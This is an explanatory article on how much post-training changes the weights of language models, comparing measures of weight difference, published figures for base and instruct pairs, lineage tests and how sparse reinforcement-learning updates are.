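# How much post-training changes the weights of a language model

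## Base models, instruct models and ways to measure the difference between them

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually train such a model in two phases. Pretraining runs on trillions of words and produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns the base model into an instruct model (or chat model), which answers questions and follows requests. The two models behave very differently, but their weights often differ by only a few percent or less. Common measures of this difference can give results that vary by a factor of ten or more for the same pair of models.

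### Weights and architecture

Most of a model's weights are in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The model splits its input into tokens (words or parts of words) and looks up a row of numbers for each token in an embedding matrix. These rows then pass through a stack of layers, also called blocks. As Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread*, the model has several dozen layers, and in each one it computes an internal state for every position in the text. A mechanism called attention lets the state at one position draw on the states at earlier positions but not later ones. The answer comes from the state at the last position after the final layer.

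Each layer mostly multiplies these states by weight matrices. Attention uses four, called the query, key, value and output matrices. A feed-forward network, or MLP, adds three more in most current models. Short lists of normalization weights keep the numbers in a workable range. After the final layer, another matrix called the output head turns the last state into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

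A model's architecture specifies the number of layers, the shape of each matrix and the order of operations. Training changes the weights but not the architecture. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, has 32 layers, each with nine arrays of weights, called tensors. The embedding matrix, a final normalization list and the output head bring the total to 291 tensors. In *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, Wang (2026) matched all 291 between the base and instruct versions, as well as all 339 tensors of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B.

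### From base model to instruct model

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the full training process for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and code. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next tokens more likely. A midtraining stage of 100 billion tokens follows, with more code, mathematics and question answering, and then a stage on long documents produces the base model. The developers deliberately included some instruction data and worked reasoning in the midtraining mix, so subtracting the base model's weights from the instruct model's misses part of the change that prepared the model to be an assistant.

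Post-training of the main Olmo 3 models has three stages:

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT).** Developers collect requests with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers token by token.
- **Direct preference optimization (DPO).** The data are pairs of answers to the same request, and training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.
- **Reinforcement learning (RL).** The model generates its own answers, a reward scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones likelier.

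Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. The dominant algorithm is GRPO (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026, *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*). It samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Researchers don't all use the term "reinforcement learning" in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) includes DPO, even though the model samples no answers during DPO training.

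For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 Think model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, base training took about 47 days and post-training about nine. Much of those nine days went into trial runs and evaluation, so the post-training that produced the final weights took less time than that. Olmo 3 RL-Zero goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. One base model can have several descendants, each with its own weight difference.

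What matters for measurement is that every stage starts from the weights the previous stage ended with. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) lists the chain for OLMo 2 1B, a smaller and older relative. SFT starts from the end of midtraining, DPO from the final SFT model, and RLVR from the final DPO model. The total difference is therefore an exact sum:

instruct − base = change in SFT + change in DPO + change in RL

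The sizes of the changes do not add up in the same way. Suppose SFT moves the weights by 10% of their size and DPO then moves them by 0.1% at right angles to the first move. The total is √(0.1² + 0.001²), or 10.0005%, so DPO adds only 0.0005 percentage points. This example is realistic. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) reports that the SFT stages of released models move the weights at least a hundred times as far as the DPO stages do. The smaller changes are visible only when developers release a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) after each stage.

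### Subtracting one model from another

Post-training starts from the base weights and normally keeps the shape of every weight array, so each weight in the instruct model corresponds to the one at the same position in the base model. Subtracting the base weights from the instruct weights gives the weight difference, which some papers call the delta or the task vector. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses the same correspondence to compare individual attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, in the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B. In *Shadow-FT*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) also rely on it when they fine-tune the base model and add the resulting weight changes directly to the instruct model.

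For the subtraction to be meaningful, the two models' matrices must have the same shapes and their hidden units must be in the same order. The order within a feed-forward network is arbitrary, because shuffling the rows of two of its matrices and the columns of the third in the same way does not change what the network computes. Wang shuffled the 8,960 hidden units in one layer of the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model. The layer's outputs stayed within 0.00001 of the originals, but the cosine similarity between the base and instruct feed-forward weights (where 1 means the same direction) fell from about 1.000 to about 0.002. A base model and its instruct model share an order because the instruct model's training starts from the base model's weights. Two models trained separately would have no reason to share one, so the difference between their weights would mean little even if they behaved alike.

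The correspondence has exceptions, mostly in the input and output layers. Instruct models use a chat template, with special tokens that mark where the user's and assistant's turns begin and end. The base model often already has embedding rows for these tokens, so the embedding matrices have the same shape in both models, but the rows serve no function yet in the base model. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), chat-formatted prompts made Qwen3-1.7B-Base produce gibberish.

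If the tokens do not exist yet, developers have to enlarge the vocabulary. Even a single padding token, which fills up short texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length, adds a row to the embedding matrix and enlarges the output head. *1.5-Pints Technical Report* (2024) describes avoiding this problem by pretraining with an enlarged vocabulary of 32,064 tokens. Larger extensions occur when a model is adapted to a new language or field. *OWL* (2023) describes a model for IT operations whose vocabulary grew from 32,000 to 48,553 tokens, with the new rows appended below the old ones. The weight difference can be computed only for the old rows, because the new ones have no counterparts in the base model.

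Some models also use one matrix as both the embedding and the output head. Counting that matrix twice would distort any figure for the whole model. Changing one of its rows alters both how the model represents a token as input and how likely it is to output that token. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes a model whose developers trained only the new rows of such a matrix on 600 billion tokens before they updated the rest of the model.

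When only some of the weights match, studies usually compare those and treat the rest separately. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) computes its norms over the attention, feed-forward and normalization weights and, for one model family, adds only the compatible embedding rows. Wang's figures cover the layers but not the embedding, the final normalization or the output head. The comparison cannot be made when the base model is not public. Wu and colleagues name Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-Next as models without a released base.

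### Six measures and a four-weight example

Let W be a weight matrix of the base model, W′ the matching matrix of the instruct model, and D = W′ − W their difference. Each matrix has n entries, and w and w′ are single entries of W and W′. The Frobenius norm ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is the length of the matrix read as one long vector. W · W′ is the sum of the products of matching entries.

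In a matrix of four weights, the base values might be (0.0200, −0.0150, 0.0005, 0.0300) and the instruct values (0.0202, −0.0150, 0.0007, 0.0300). The first and third weights have risen by 0.0002, and the other two are unchanged.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relative change | ‖D‖ / ‖W‖ | 0.7% |
| Cosine similarity | (W · W′) / (‖W‖ × ‖W′‖) | 0.99998 |
| Summed absolute gap | Σ abs(w′ − w) / (Σ abs(w) + Σ abs(w′)) | 0.3% |
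| Mean per-weight relative change | (1/n) × Σ (abs(w′ − w) / abs(w)) | 10% |
| Update sparsity | share of entries with w′ = w | 50% |
| Rank of the difference | number of non-zero singular values of D | 1 out of 2 |

The relative change is the most common measure. Here ‖D‖ is 0.00028 and ‖W‖ is 0.039, which gives 0.7%. Because the norm squares each entry, large weights and large changes influence it most. For a model with hundreds of matrices, the result also depends on how one combines them. Shiromani divides the norm of the whole difference by the norm of all the base weights, while Wang computes a ratio for each tensor and averages the ratios within a layer. Suppose a matrix of norm 10 and another of norm 1 each change by 0.1. The average of the two ratios is 5.5%, but the pooled ratio is 1.4%, because tensors with small norms count far more in Wang's average.

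Cosine similarity compares directions, and it follows from the relative change if the difference is at right angles to the base weights. Let the relative change be e, so that ‖D‖ = e‖W‖. At right angles, W · D is zero, and W · W′ = W · (W + D) = ‖W‖². By Pythagoras, ‖W′‖ = ‖W‖ × √(1 + e²). Dividing gives:

cosine = 1 / √(1 + e²)

A relative change of 5% thus gives a cosine of about 0.9988, and even 15% gives 0.989. In a space with millions of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so the formula is a sensible first guess for real matrices. A cosine of 0.99 is less impressive than it sounds because, for small e, the cosine falls short of 1 by only about e²/2, so large differences in e barely change it. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) reports this problem with existing similarity scores, which were close to 1.0 for models with a shared base and could not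 separate different kinds of post-training. The cosine also misses uniform scaling. Multiplying every weight by 1.05 leaves it at exactly 1, although the relative change is 5%. Wang reports both measures for that reason.

In *Shadow-FT*, Wu and colleagues use the summed absolute gap, σ. It adds up the absolute differences between the two models' weights, without squaring them, and divides by the sum of both models' absolute weights. When the models are close, that denominator is about twice the base model's sum, so σ is about half of what dividing by the base weights alone would give. In the example, the changes add up to 0.0004 and the absolute weights of the two models to 0.1314, so σ is 0.3%. Dividing by the base weights alone would give 0.6%. The gap of "less than 2%" that Wu and colleagues report for Llama-3.1-8B would therefore be a little over 3% on the more usual scale.

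Averaging the relative change of each weight counts every weight equally and gives a much larger number. *TopoTuner* (Erol, Hariprashad and colleagues, 2026) uses this average as a baseline for deciding which matrices to freeze during fine-tuning. In the example, the four weights change by 1%, 0%, 40% and 0%, so the mean is about 10%. Almost all of it comes from the third weight, which was tiny to begin with. The measure is undefined when a base weight is exactly zero, and a few near-zero weights can dominate it. It is reasonable for studying individual weights, but it is a poor guide to how far a matrix as a whole has moved.

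### Number formats and unchanged weights

Whether a weight counts as unchanged depends on the number format used to store it. Most open models use bfloat16 (bf16), as do all eight model pairs in Wang's comparison. This 16-bit format has one bit for the sign, eight for the power of two and seven for the digits. It provides 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. The gap between neighbouring values is therefore between 1/256 and 1/128 of the weight (Singh, 2026, *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*), which gives a precision of about two to three significant decimal digits. Another 16-bit format, fp16, has ten bits for the digits, and its steps are eight times finer, according to *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026).

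The steps between bf16 values grow with the size of the weight. They are about 0.00012 near 0.02 and about 0.000004 near 0.0005. In the example, a rise of 0.0002 therefore moves the first weight by one step and the third by about fifty. Training programs often keep a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, called the master weights, and round it to bf16 for computation, so a master weight can change while the stored bf16 weight stays the same.

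Update sparsity is the share of parameters whose stored value is the same before and after training. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that this is different from model sparsity, which means that many of a model's weights are zero.

Researchers disagree on when two weights count as equal. Mukherjee and colleagues treat them as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001. That works for large weights, whose bf16 steps are wider than the tolerance, but a weight below about 0.002 can move by a full step or more and still count as unchanged. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, criticize the fixed tolerance and instead count a weight as unchanged if the two values differ by at most 0.1% of the larger. Since the smallest bf16 step is about 0.4% of a weight's value, only identical stored values pass this test. Miahi and Belilovsky also require identical bits, but they mainly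 compare the weights before and after a single training step. Their percentages are therefore not comparable with those for two released models, which are separated by much more training.

### Singular values, rank and behaviour

A matrix turns input vectors into output vectors. Any matrix is a sum of simple parts, each of which picks out one direction in the input, stretches it by some factor and sends it to one direction in the output. The stretching factors are the singular values. Their squares add up to the squared Frobenius norm, so the parts with the largest singular values contribute most to the matrix's size. Researchers call the directions of those parts the principal directions.

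The rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values. If the four example weights are arranged in two rows of two, both changes fall in the first column, so the difference has rank 1. If the fourth weight had changed instead of the third, the difference would have had rank 2, with the same norm and update sparsity. Changing only a few weights therefore does not guarantee a low rank, and raising every weight by the same amount gives a difference of rank 1. The distinction matters because LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that uses relatively few computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains only an added matrix of low rank. Mukherjee and colleagues give the rank as a percentage of the largest possible rank. A high percentage should be interpreted with some caution, because even tiny singular values count, and rounding noise alone can make nearly all of them non-zero.

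None of these measures captures how differently two models behave. Wang illustrated this with a second control. Multiplying the normalization weights in a layer by arbitrary factors, and dividing the matching columns of the next matrices by the same factors, leaves the output unchanged. With random factors between 0.5 and 2, the measured difference between the base and instruct attention weights grew by 7 to 23 times in the three models tested.

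Researchers often measure the difference in behaviour between two models with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities they give to the next token. If the models assign probabilities p and q to each token, the divergence is the sum of p × log(p/q) over the vocabulary, averaged over many positions in a text. It is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. With only two possible tokens, probabilities of 60% and 40% in one model and 50% and 50% in the other give a divergence of 0.02. Swapping p and q changes the result.

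Shiromani relates this measure to changes in the weights. When the weights move a small distance in a fixed direction, the KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so doubling the distance quadruples the divergence. The divergence also depends on the direction, so two weight differences of equal size can change a model's output by very different amounts.

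## Measured differences between released base and instruct models

In most published comparisons, the weights of a base model and its instruct model differ by no more than a few percent. Wang measured eight pairs from four model families, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights per model, and found a mean relative change below 5% in six of them. The other two pairs, both from Meta's Llama 3.2 release, differ by 11% and 15.6%. A few older pairs differ more, one of them by 61%.

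### Eight pairs from 2024

The table gives Wang's mean relative change over all layers, the range from layer to layer, and the cosine similarity.

| Model pair | Layers | Mean relative change | Range across layers | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 32 | 0.6% | 0.4–1% | 0.999 or more |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 1.1% | 1–2% | 0.999 or more |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 1.5% | 1–2% | 0.999 or more |
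| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 4.5% | 4–5% | 0.999 or more |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 4.5% | 4–5% | 0.998 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 4.9% | 4–8% | 0.998–0.999 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 11.0% | 10–12% | 0.991–0.995 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 15.6% | 12–17% | 0.990–0.995 |

In a matrix whose weights are typically about 0.02 in size, a relative change of 1.5% moves a typical weight by 0.0003, which is two or three steps of the bf16 format. A relative change of 0.6%, as in the closest pair in the table, moves it by 0.00012, or about one step, which is the smallest change bf16 can record for a weight of that size.

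Because an average could hide a large change in one tensor, Wang checked individual tensors in three of the pairs. The largest change was 2.9% in Mistral-7B-v0.3, 1.8% in Qwen2.5-3B and 19.2% in Llama-3.2-1B, so post-training did not rewrite any single matrix in these models.

Small changes can still be spread across most of a model's tensors. When Wang compared the stored bytes of each tensor, only 2 of the 339 tensors in Qwen2.5-7B were identical in the base and instruct models, and both were short lists of bias values. In Llama-3.1-8B, none of the 291 matched. The comparison doesn't show how many weights changed within each tensor, because a large matrix holds millions of weights and a change in one is enough to make the bytes differ. It therefore doesn't establish Wang's conclusion that post-training shifts every parameter.

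Fine-tuning can change most of the individual weights in a layer even when the relative change in the model's weights is small. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) reports both measures for a model that its developers fine-tuned to give decisions in a single pass. The norm of the change was 6.34, compared with 1,427.2 for the weights themselves, a relative change of 0.44%. In the three layers sampled, 93% or 94% of the stored 16-bit values changed. In the embedding matrix only 19% did, probably because most tokens in the vocabulary never appeared in the training data.

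### Discrepancies in the figures

Some of Wang's numbers are inconsistent. The abstract, which also appears on Wang's ICML 2026 page, puts the relative change below 13%, but the main table lists values up to 15.6%. The abstract also reports zero identical tensors, while the body of the paper mentions the two in Qwen2.5-7B.

A more serious problem is that an appendix lists the mean change of three pairs again, describes it as the same quantity, and gives different values:

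| Model pair | Main table | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.6% | 12.2% |

For Llama-3.2-1B, the cosine similarities help show which figure is right. If the change is at right angles to the base weights, a 12.2% change gives a cosine of 0.993 and a 15.6% change gives 0.988. Wang reports 0.990 to 0.995, which fits the appendix's 12.2% better. The other two cases cannot be resolved this way, because all the candidate values give cosines above 0.999, so Mistral-7B-v0.3 may not be the closest pair. Either way, the change in every pair is between about 0.5% and 16%.

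### Other measures of the same closeness

Wu and colleagues extend the comparison to larger and newer models. Doubling their gap σ gives a rough relative change, as explained earlier. The conversion works well if the changes are distributed much like the weights. If a minority of weights changed far more than the rest, the true relative change is higher than the doubled gap, because the Frobenius norm squares each entry.

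For Llama-3.1-8B, the paper reports a gap of 0.016 in the main text and 0.018 in the appendix. Doubling these gives 3.2% to 3.6%, about one percentage point below Wang's 4.5%, which is reasonable agreement for two studies that average differently. The gap for Qwen2.5-32B is only 0.004, or about 0.8% when doubled, so the base and instruct weights are also close in a model four times as large as any in Wang's set.

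The pairs from Alibaba's newer Qwen3 family, released in 2025, have larger gaps, from 0.027 to 0.042, which correspond to a relative change of roughly 5% to 8%. According to the paper's main text, paired models stay below 0.03, but the higher Qwen3 values exceed that limit.

*DOCS* (Min and Wang, 2025) uses a measure that does not depend on the order of the neurons. It treats each matrix as a set of columns, one for each neuron or similar unit. For each column in one matrix, it records the highest absolute cosine similarity with any column in the other, then repeats this with the matrices swapped. It fits a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long tail on the high side, to each of the two lists and takes the curve's location parameter. The DOCS score is the average of the two location parameters and lies between 0 and 1.

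Every matrix that Min and Wang compared between base and instruct models in the Yi-1.5, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 families had a DOCS score above 0.7. These scores are not on the same scale as Wang's cosines of 0.998 and above. DOCS fits a Gumbel curve to the columns' best matches. When nearly all of those matches are just below 1, their tail is on the low side and the curve fits badly, so a few columns with poor matches can pull the score down a long way. There is no reliable way to convert a DOCS score into a relative change in the weights. Min and Wang infer from the high scores that the two models largely keep the same foundational knowledge, but a comparison of weights can't establish what a model knows.

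Companies that store models also care how much post-training changes the weights. *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) studied the language models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them. By early 2025 the site held 447,457 fine-tuned models, which took up more than 99% of the storage for language models. In three models fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B, the differences from the base weights formed narrow bell curves around zero.

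They then tested ways to shrink a random sample of 1,742 model repositories. Removing duplicate files reduced it by only about 4%, from 20.16 to 19.38 terabytes. Their full method, which also removes repeated tensors and compresses the bit-by-bit difference between a fine-tuned model and its base, reduced it by 49.5%. Exact copies were rare, so most of the saving came from files that were similar but not identical.

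Some fine-tuned models differ more from their base models. One study gives a standard deviation of 0.015 to 0.05 for the base weights and 0 to 0.02 for the changes. Even if the largest changes occurred in the model with the largest weights, the relative change would be 0.02/0.05, or 40%. The sample includes models that members of the public trained for many purposes, so it covers a wider range than the developers' own instruct models.

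### How far apart unrelated models are

A change of 5% counts as small only in comparison with what two separately trained models would show. Suppose two matrices W and W′ have the same norm and a cosine similarity of c. The squared norm of their difference is ‖W‖² + ‖W′‖² − 2(W · W′), which equals 2‖W‖² × (1 − c). Therefore:

relative change = √(2 − 2c)

Two unrelated matrices have a cosine near zero, so the relative change from one to the other is about √2, or 141%. Even the 15.6% change in Llama-3.2-1B is only about a ninth of that, and the change in Qwen2.5-7B is about a hundredth.

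Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3.1-8B are useful to compare because their architectures are almost identical apart from the embedding and output matrices. Wang and colleagues subtracted the Llama base weights from those of three Mistral-family models. The differences were much larger and much less structured than those between the Llama fine-tunes and the Llama base.

One study counted how many of the 16 bits in each stored weight differ between two models. Unrelated models differ in more than 6 bits per weight on average, spread almost evenly over the sign, the mantissa and most of the exponent. Between a model and its fine-tuned descendant, the differing bits are mostly the lowest bits of the mantissa, and the sign almost never changes.

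Part of the distance between unrelated models comes from the arbitrary order of their internal units, as in the earlier example of a shuffled feed-forward layer. Attention heads can also swap places, as long as the query, key, value and output matrices all follow the new order. When Wang shuffled the heads in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the mean cosine of the attention weights fell from above 0.999 to between 0.07 and 0.15. It stayed slightly above zero, probably because a random shuffle often leaves a head or two in place.

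These controls show that models with similar abilities need not have similar weights, so similar abilities alone do not explain the closeness. The shuffled layers compute the same function as the originals but have almost nothing in common with them when compared entry by entry. A low cosine therefore does not prove that two models behave differently.

### Continued pretraining moves the weights much further

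Models that share a starting point can still end up with substantially different weights. Alibaba made its Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math models by continuing to pretrain the Qwen2.5 base models on large amounts of code and mathematics. Wang compared the weights of four of these models with those of their base models and found cosine similarities of 0.53 to 0.75.

Wang gives a relative change of 0.831 for Coder-7B but only 0.305 to 0.469 for the other three models, although one of those has a lower cosine than Coder-7B. The three lower figures appear to have been divided by the sum of both models' norms, which halves the result. Wang uses such a symmetric ratio in the head-shuffling test, where it almost exactly matches half of √(2 − 2c), with c being the cosine. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine of 0.0727 gives 0.681, and Wang reports 0.6808. The last column below puts all the models on the usual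 scale. Where it gives a range, one end comes from the cosine and the other from the published ratio, which is doubled for every model except Coder-7B.

| Model compared with its Qwen2.5 base | Cosine similarity | Published ratio | Estimated relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.9997 | 0.015 | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.752 | 0.305 | 61–70% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 0.704 | 0.358 | 72–77% |
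| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.637 | 0.831 | 83–85% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.526 | 0.469 | 94–97% |

The corrected values agree with *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026), which examined thirteen released base and instruct pairs along with several Coder and Math models. It describes the updates in the Coder and Math models as about as large as the weights themselves. Coder-7B is more than fifty times as far from the base model as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is.

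Wang's abstract calls Qwen2.5-Coder "independently trained", but the body of the paper explains that it started from the Qwen2.5 base. The cosines of 0.53 or more show this common origin, because independent training would have produced values near zero. The comparison also shows that enough further training can move a model most of the way to the distance between independently trained models.

Wang proposes that standard post-training keeps a model close to its base, while long enough continued pretraining moves it away. One of Wang's own measurements makes this boundary look less clear. Google's Gemma-1-2B and its instruct version differ by 61%, as much as the lower estimate for Coder-3B. Google may have trained the instruct model unusually hard, or started it from a different checkpoint than the base model it published. The average may also be misleading, since a few tensors with small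 norms can raise it considerably. A breakdown by tensor would help decide between these explanations, but Wang does not give one for this pair.

### What lineage tests infer from the weights

The large gap between related and unrelated models makes it possible to work out where a model came from. Such lineage tests matter when someone releases a model without saying which base it uses, or claims to have trained it from scratch. *Who Built This Model?* compares four tests that need only the weights:

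- **AWM** matches up the layers of two models and scores the similarity of their attention weights.
- **HuRef** builds a fingerprint from products of attention matrices.
- **PDF** computes the standard deviation of the weights in each layer and correlates the two models' sequences.
- **Trace**, the paper's own test, does the same with the Frobenius norm of each type of matrix.

The paper applied them to 27 pairs of unrelated models, 10 pairs of different-sized models from the same series, and 20 pairs in which one model was made by post-training the other.

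| Test | Unrelated models | Same series, different size | Shared base |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | 0.0003–0.008 | 0.0007–0.67 | 0.997–1.000 |
| HuRef | −0.10 to 0.38 | not applicable | 0.996–1.000 |
| PDF | 0.48–0.96 | 0.57–0.99 | 0.997–1.000 |
| Trace | 0.03–0.62 | 0.45–0.93 | 0.997–1.000 |

All four tests give models with a shared base a score of almost exactly 1, and no other pair reaches that level. Lower scores are less reliable. Five unrelated pairs score above 0.92 on PDF, presumably because separately trained models can develop similar patterns of weight sizes from layer to layer. Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B score 0.38 on HuRef, although the paper lists them as unrelated, while all the other unrelated pairs score within 0.1 of zero.

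Among pairs of models of different sizes, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and the larger Mixtral-8x7B have the highest AWM score, 0.67. The other nine pairs score below 0.09. A score this high would be surprising if Mistral had trained the two models separately, so some of Mixtral's weights may have come from a 7B model.

A score near 1 is strong evidence that two models share a base. It doesn't show which model came first, because the scores are the same in both directions. The 20 shared-base pairs also include no comparison like the one between Qwen2.5-Coder and its base, so the results don't show how well the tests recognize a relationship after long continued pretraining. Wang and colleagues encountered less clear-cut cases when they sorted models into families by the number of differing bits. Llama-3 and Llama-3.1, which were released separately, differ by about 4 bits per weight, while unrelated models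 differ by 6 or more. With a cut-off of 4 bits, the method classified 93.5% of pairs correctly.

Because the usual scores are so close to 1 for all post-trained models, *Who Built This Model?* adds a more sensitive test called subspace alignment. It takes the 256 strongest output directions of each matrix in both models and measures how far the two sets have rotated apart. A score of 1 means they span the same space. The score uses only the three worst-aligned directions in the three worst-aligned layers, so it measures the largest local change. Directions ranked near 256th often have similar strengths, so even a small change in the weights can replace one with another in the set and lower the score.

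| Models compared | Subspace alignment |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B and a version fine-tuned on the full Alpaca dataset | 0.889 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.823 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.814 |
| Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.632 |
| Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.208 |
| Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.184 |

The Qwen3 models stand out, but they may not be base and instruct pairs. Laubrock lists Qwen3-8B-Base as the 8B base model and Qwen3-8B as the post-trained one. If the 4B models follow the same naming scheme, the paper compared two post-trained models, and the low scores do not measure the distance from the base. The low scores would still show that different rounds of post-training can rotate some directions far while all the ordinary similarity scores stay at 0.998 or above.

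### Why some pairs differ more than others

Wang links the size of the change to model size, the post-training recipe and the release date, and warns that the models also differ in architecture and data. Eight pairs are too few to separate all these influences, but some comparisons are still informative.

Smaller models seem to change more than larger ones in the same family. Qwen2.5-0.5B changed by 4.5%, against 1.1% for the 3B model and 1.5% for the 7B model. The Llama models changed by 15.6% at 1B, 11.0% at 3B and 4.5% at 8B, although the 8B model comes from an earlier release. This may be because developers often train small models with higher learning rates, which make each training step larger.

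But size explains only part of the variation. Among the three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the change ranges from 0.6% for Mistral to 4.5% for Llama, a factor of more than seven. Among those with 2 or 3 billion, it ranges from 1.1% to 11.0%, a factor of ten. These differences between developers are larger than the three- to fourfold differences between sizes within Qwen2.5 and Llama, so something about how each developer trains its models must matter at least as much as their size.

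Post-training changed Llama 3.2 a lot and Mistral-7B-v0.3 little. Wang suggests that the difference comes from the amount of reinforcement learning from human feedback, since Llama 3.2 had heavier preference training and Mistral went mostly through supervised fine-tuning. This explanation is doubtful because, by Shiromani's figures, supervised fine-tuning moves the weights at least a hundred times as far as DPO does. A long supervised stage or a high learning rate could explain the Llama figures just as well. There is no way to tell which explanation is right without checkpoints from the intermediate stages of Llama 3.2's training.

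*Who Built This Model?* provides the clearest evidence on any single cause. In a controlled experiment, it fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, at the same learning rate. Subspace alignment with the base model fell from 0.976 to 0.935, 0.903 and then 0.889. More training on the same kind of data thus moves the weights further, but by less for each added example. The experiment does not separate the effect of more examples from that of more training steps.

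As for release dates, Wang compared three families across two generations:

| Family | Older pair | Newer pair |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Gemma-1-2B: 61.0% | Gemma-2-2B: 4.9% |
| Mistral | Mistral-7B-v0.1: 14.0% | Mistral-7B-v0.3: 0.6% |
| Llama | Llama-2-7B: 5.2% | Llama-3.1-8B: 4.5% |

Wang describes the weight changes in Gemma and Mistral as getting smaller between 2023 and 2024, though Gemma 1 came out in February 2024, only four months before Gemma 2. The Llama figures barely changed until Llama 3.2, when they rose to 11% or more. Qwen's figures also rose, from about 1% in most Qwen2.5 models to between 5% and 8% in Qwen3. Developers have put more effort into post-training since 2024, especially for models that reason at length, so the smallest figures from that year may no longer apply to current models.

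## How many parameters reinforcement learning changes

Mukherjee and colleagues reported in May 2025 that reinforcement learning (RL) typically leaves 70% to 95% of a model's parameters unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning changes almost all of them. Later studies found the same pattern in many more models, along with some clear exceptions. The cause is less clear, but much of the difference probably comes from the lower learning rates that developers use for RL.

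### Counting unchanged weights

For their main result, Mukherjee and colleagues trained no new models. They compared public checkpoints from before and after a training stage and counted the parameters that stayed the same to within 0.00001. For SFT, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and 70B with the Allen Institute's Tulu 3 SFT models, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Eurus-2-7B-SFT. Only 6% to 15% of the parameters stayed the same. For RL, most comparisons start from a model that had already gone through SFT.

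The table gives the share of parameters that count as unchanged under this tolerance and under a tolerance a thousand times stricter. PPO, GRPO and PRIME are RL algorithms that sample answers from the model during training. KTO, ORPO and SimPO are preference-training methods similar to DPO, and the study counts all four methods, including DPO, as RL.

| Model after training | Method | Unchanged within 0.00001 | Unchanged within 0.00000001 |
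|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-7B | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | PRIME | 77.0% | 75.3% |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Tulu-3-8B | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Tulu-3-70B | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Eurus-7B | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Mistral-ORPO-alpha | ORPO | 53.2% | 50.4% |
| Mistral-ORPO-beta | ORPO | 76.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | SimPO | 76.4% | 71.0% |
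| Llama-3-8B-Base-SFT | SimPO | 86.5% | 79.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | SimPO | 89.1% | 59.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Base-SFT | SimPO | 91.4% | 62.6% |

Training changed 14.0% of the parameters in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose developers applied GRPO directly to a base model. The abstract gives a range of 5% to 30%, but the share was slightly higher for DeepSeekMath, at 31.5%, and much higher for Mistral-ORPO-alpha, at 46.8%. The smallest shares all come from preference training. Among the four models that learned from their own sampled answers, the share ranged from 14.0% to 31.5%.

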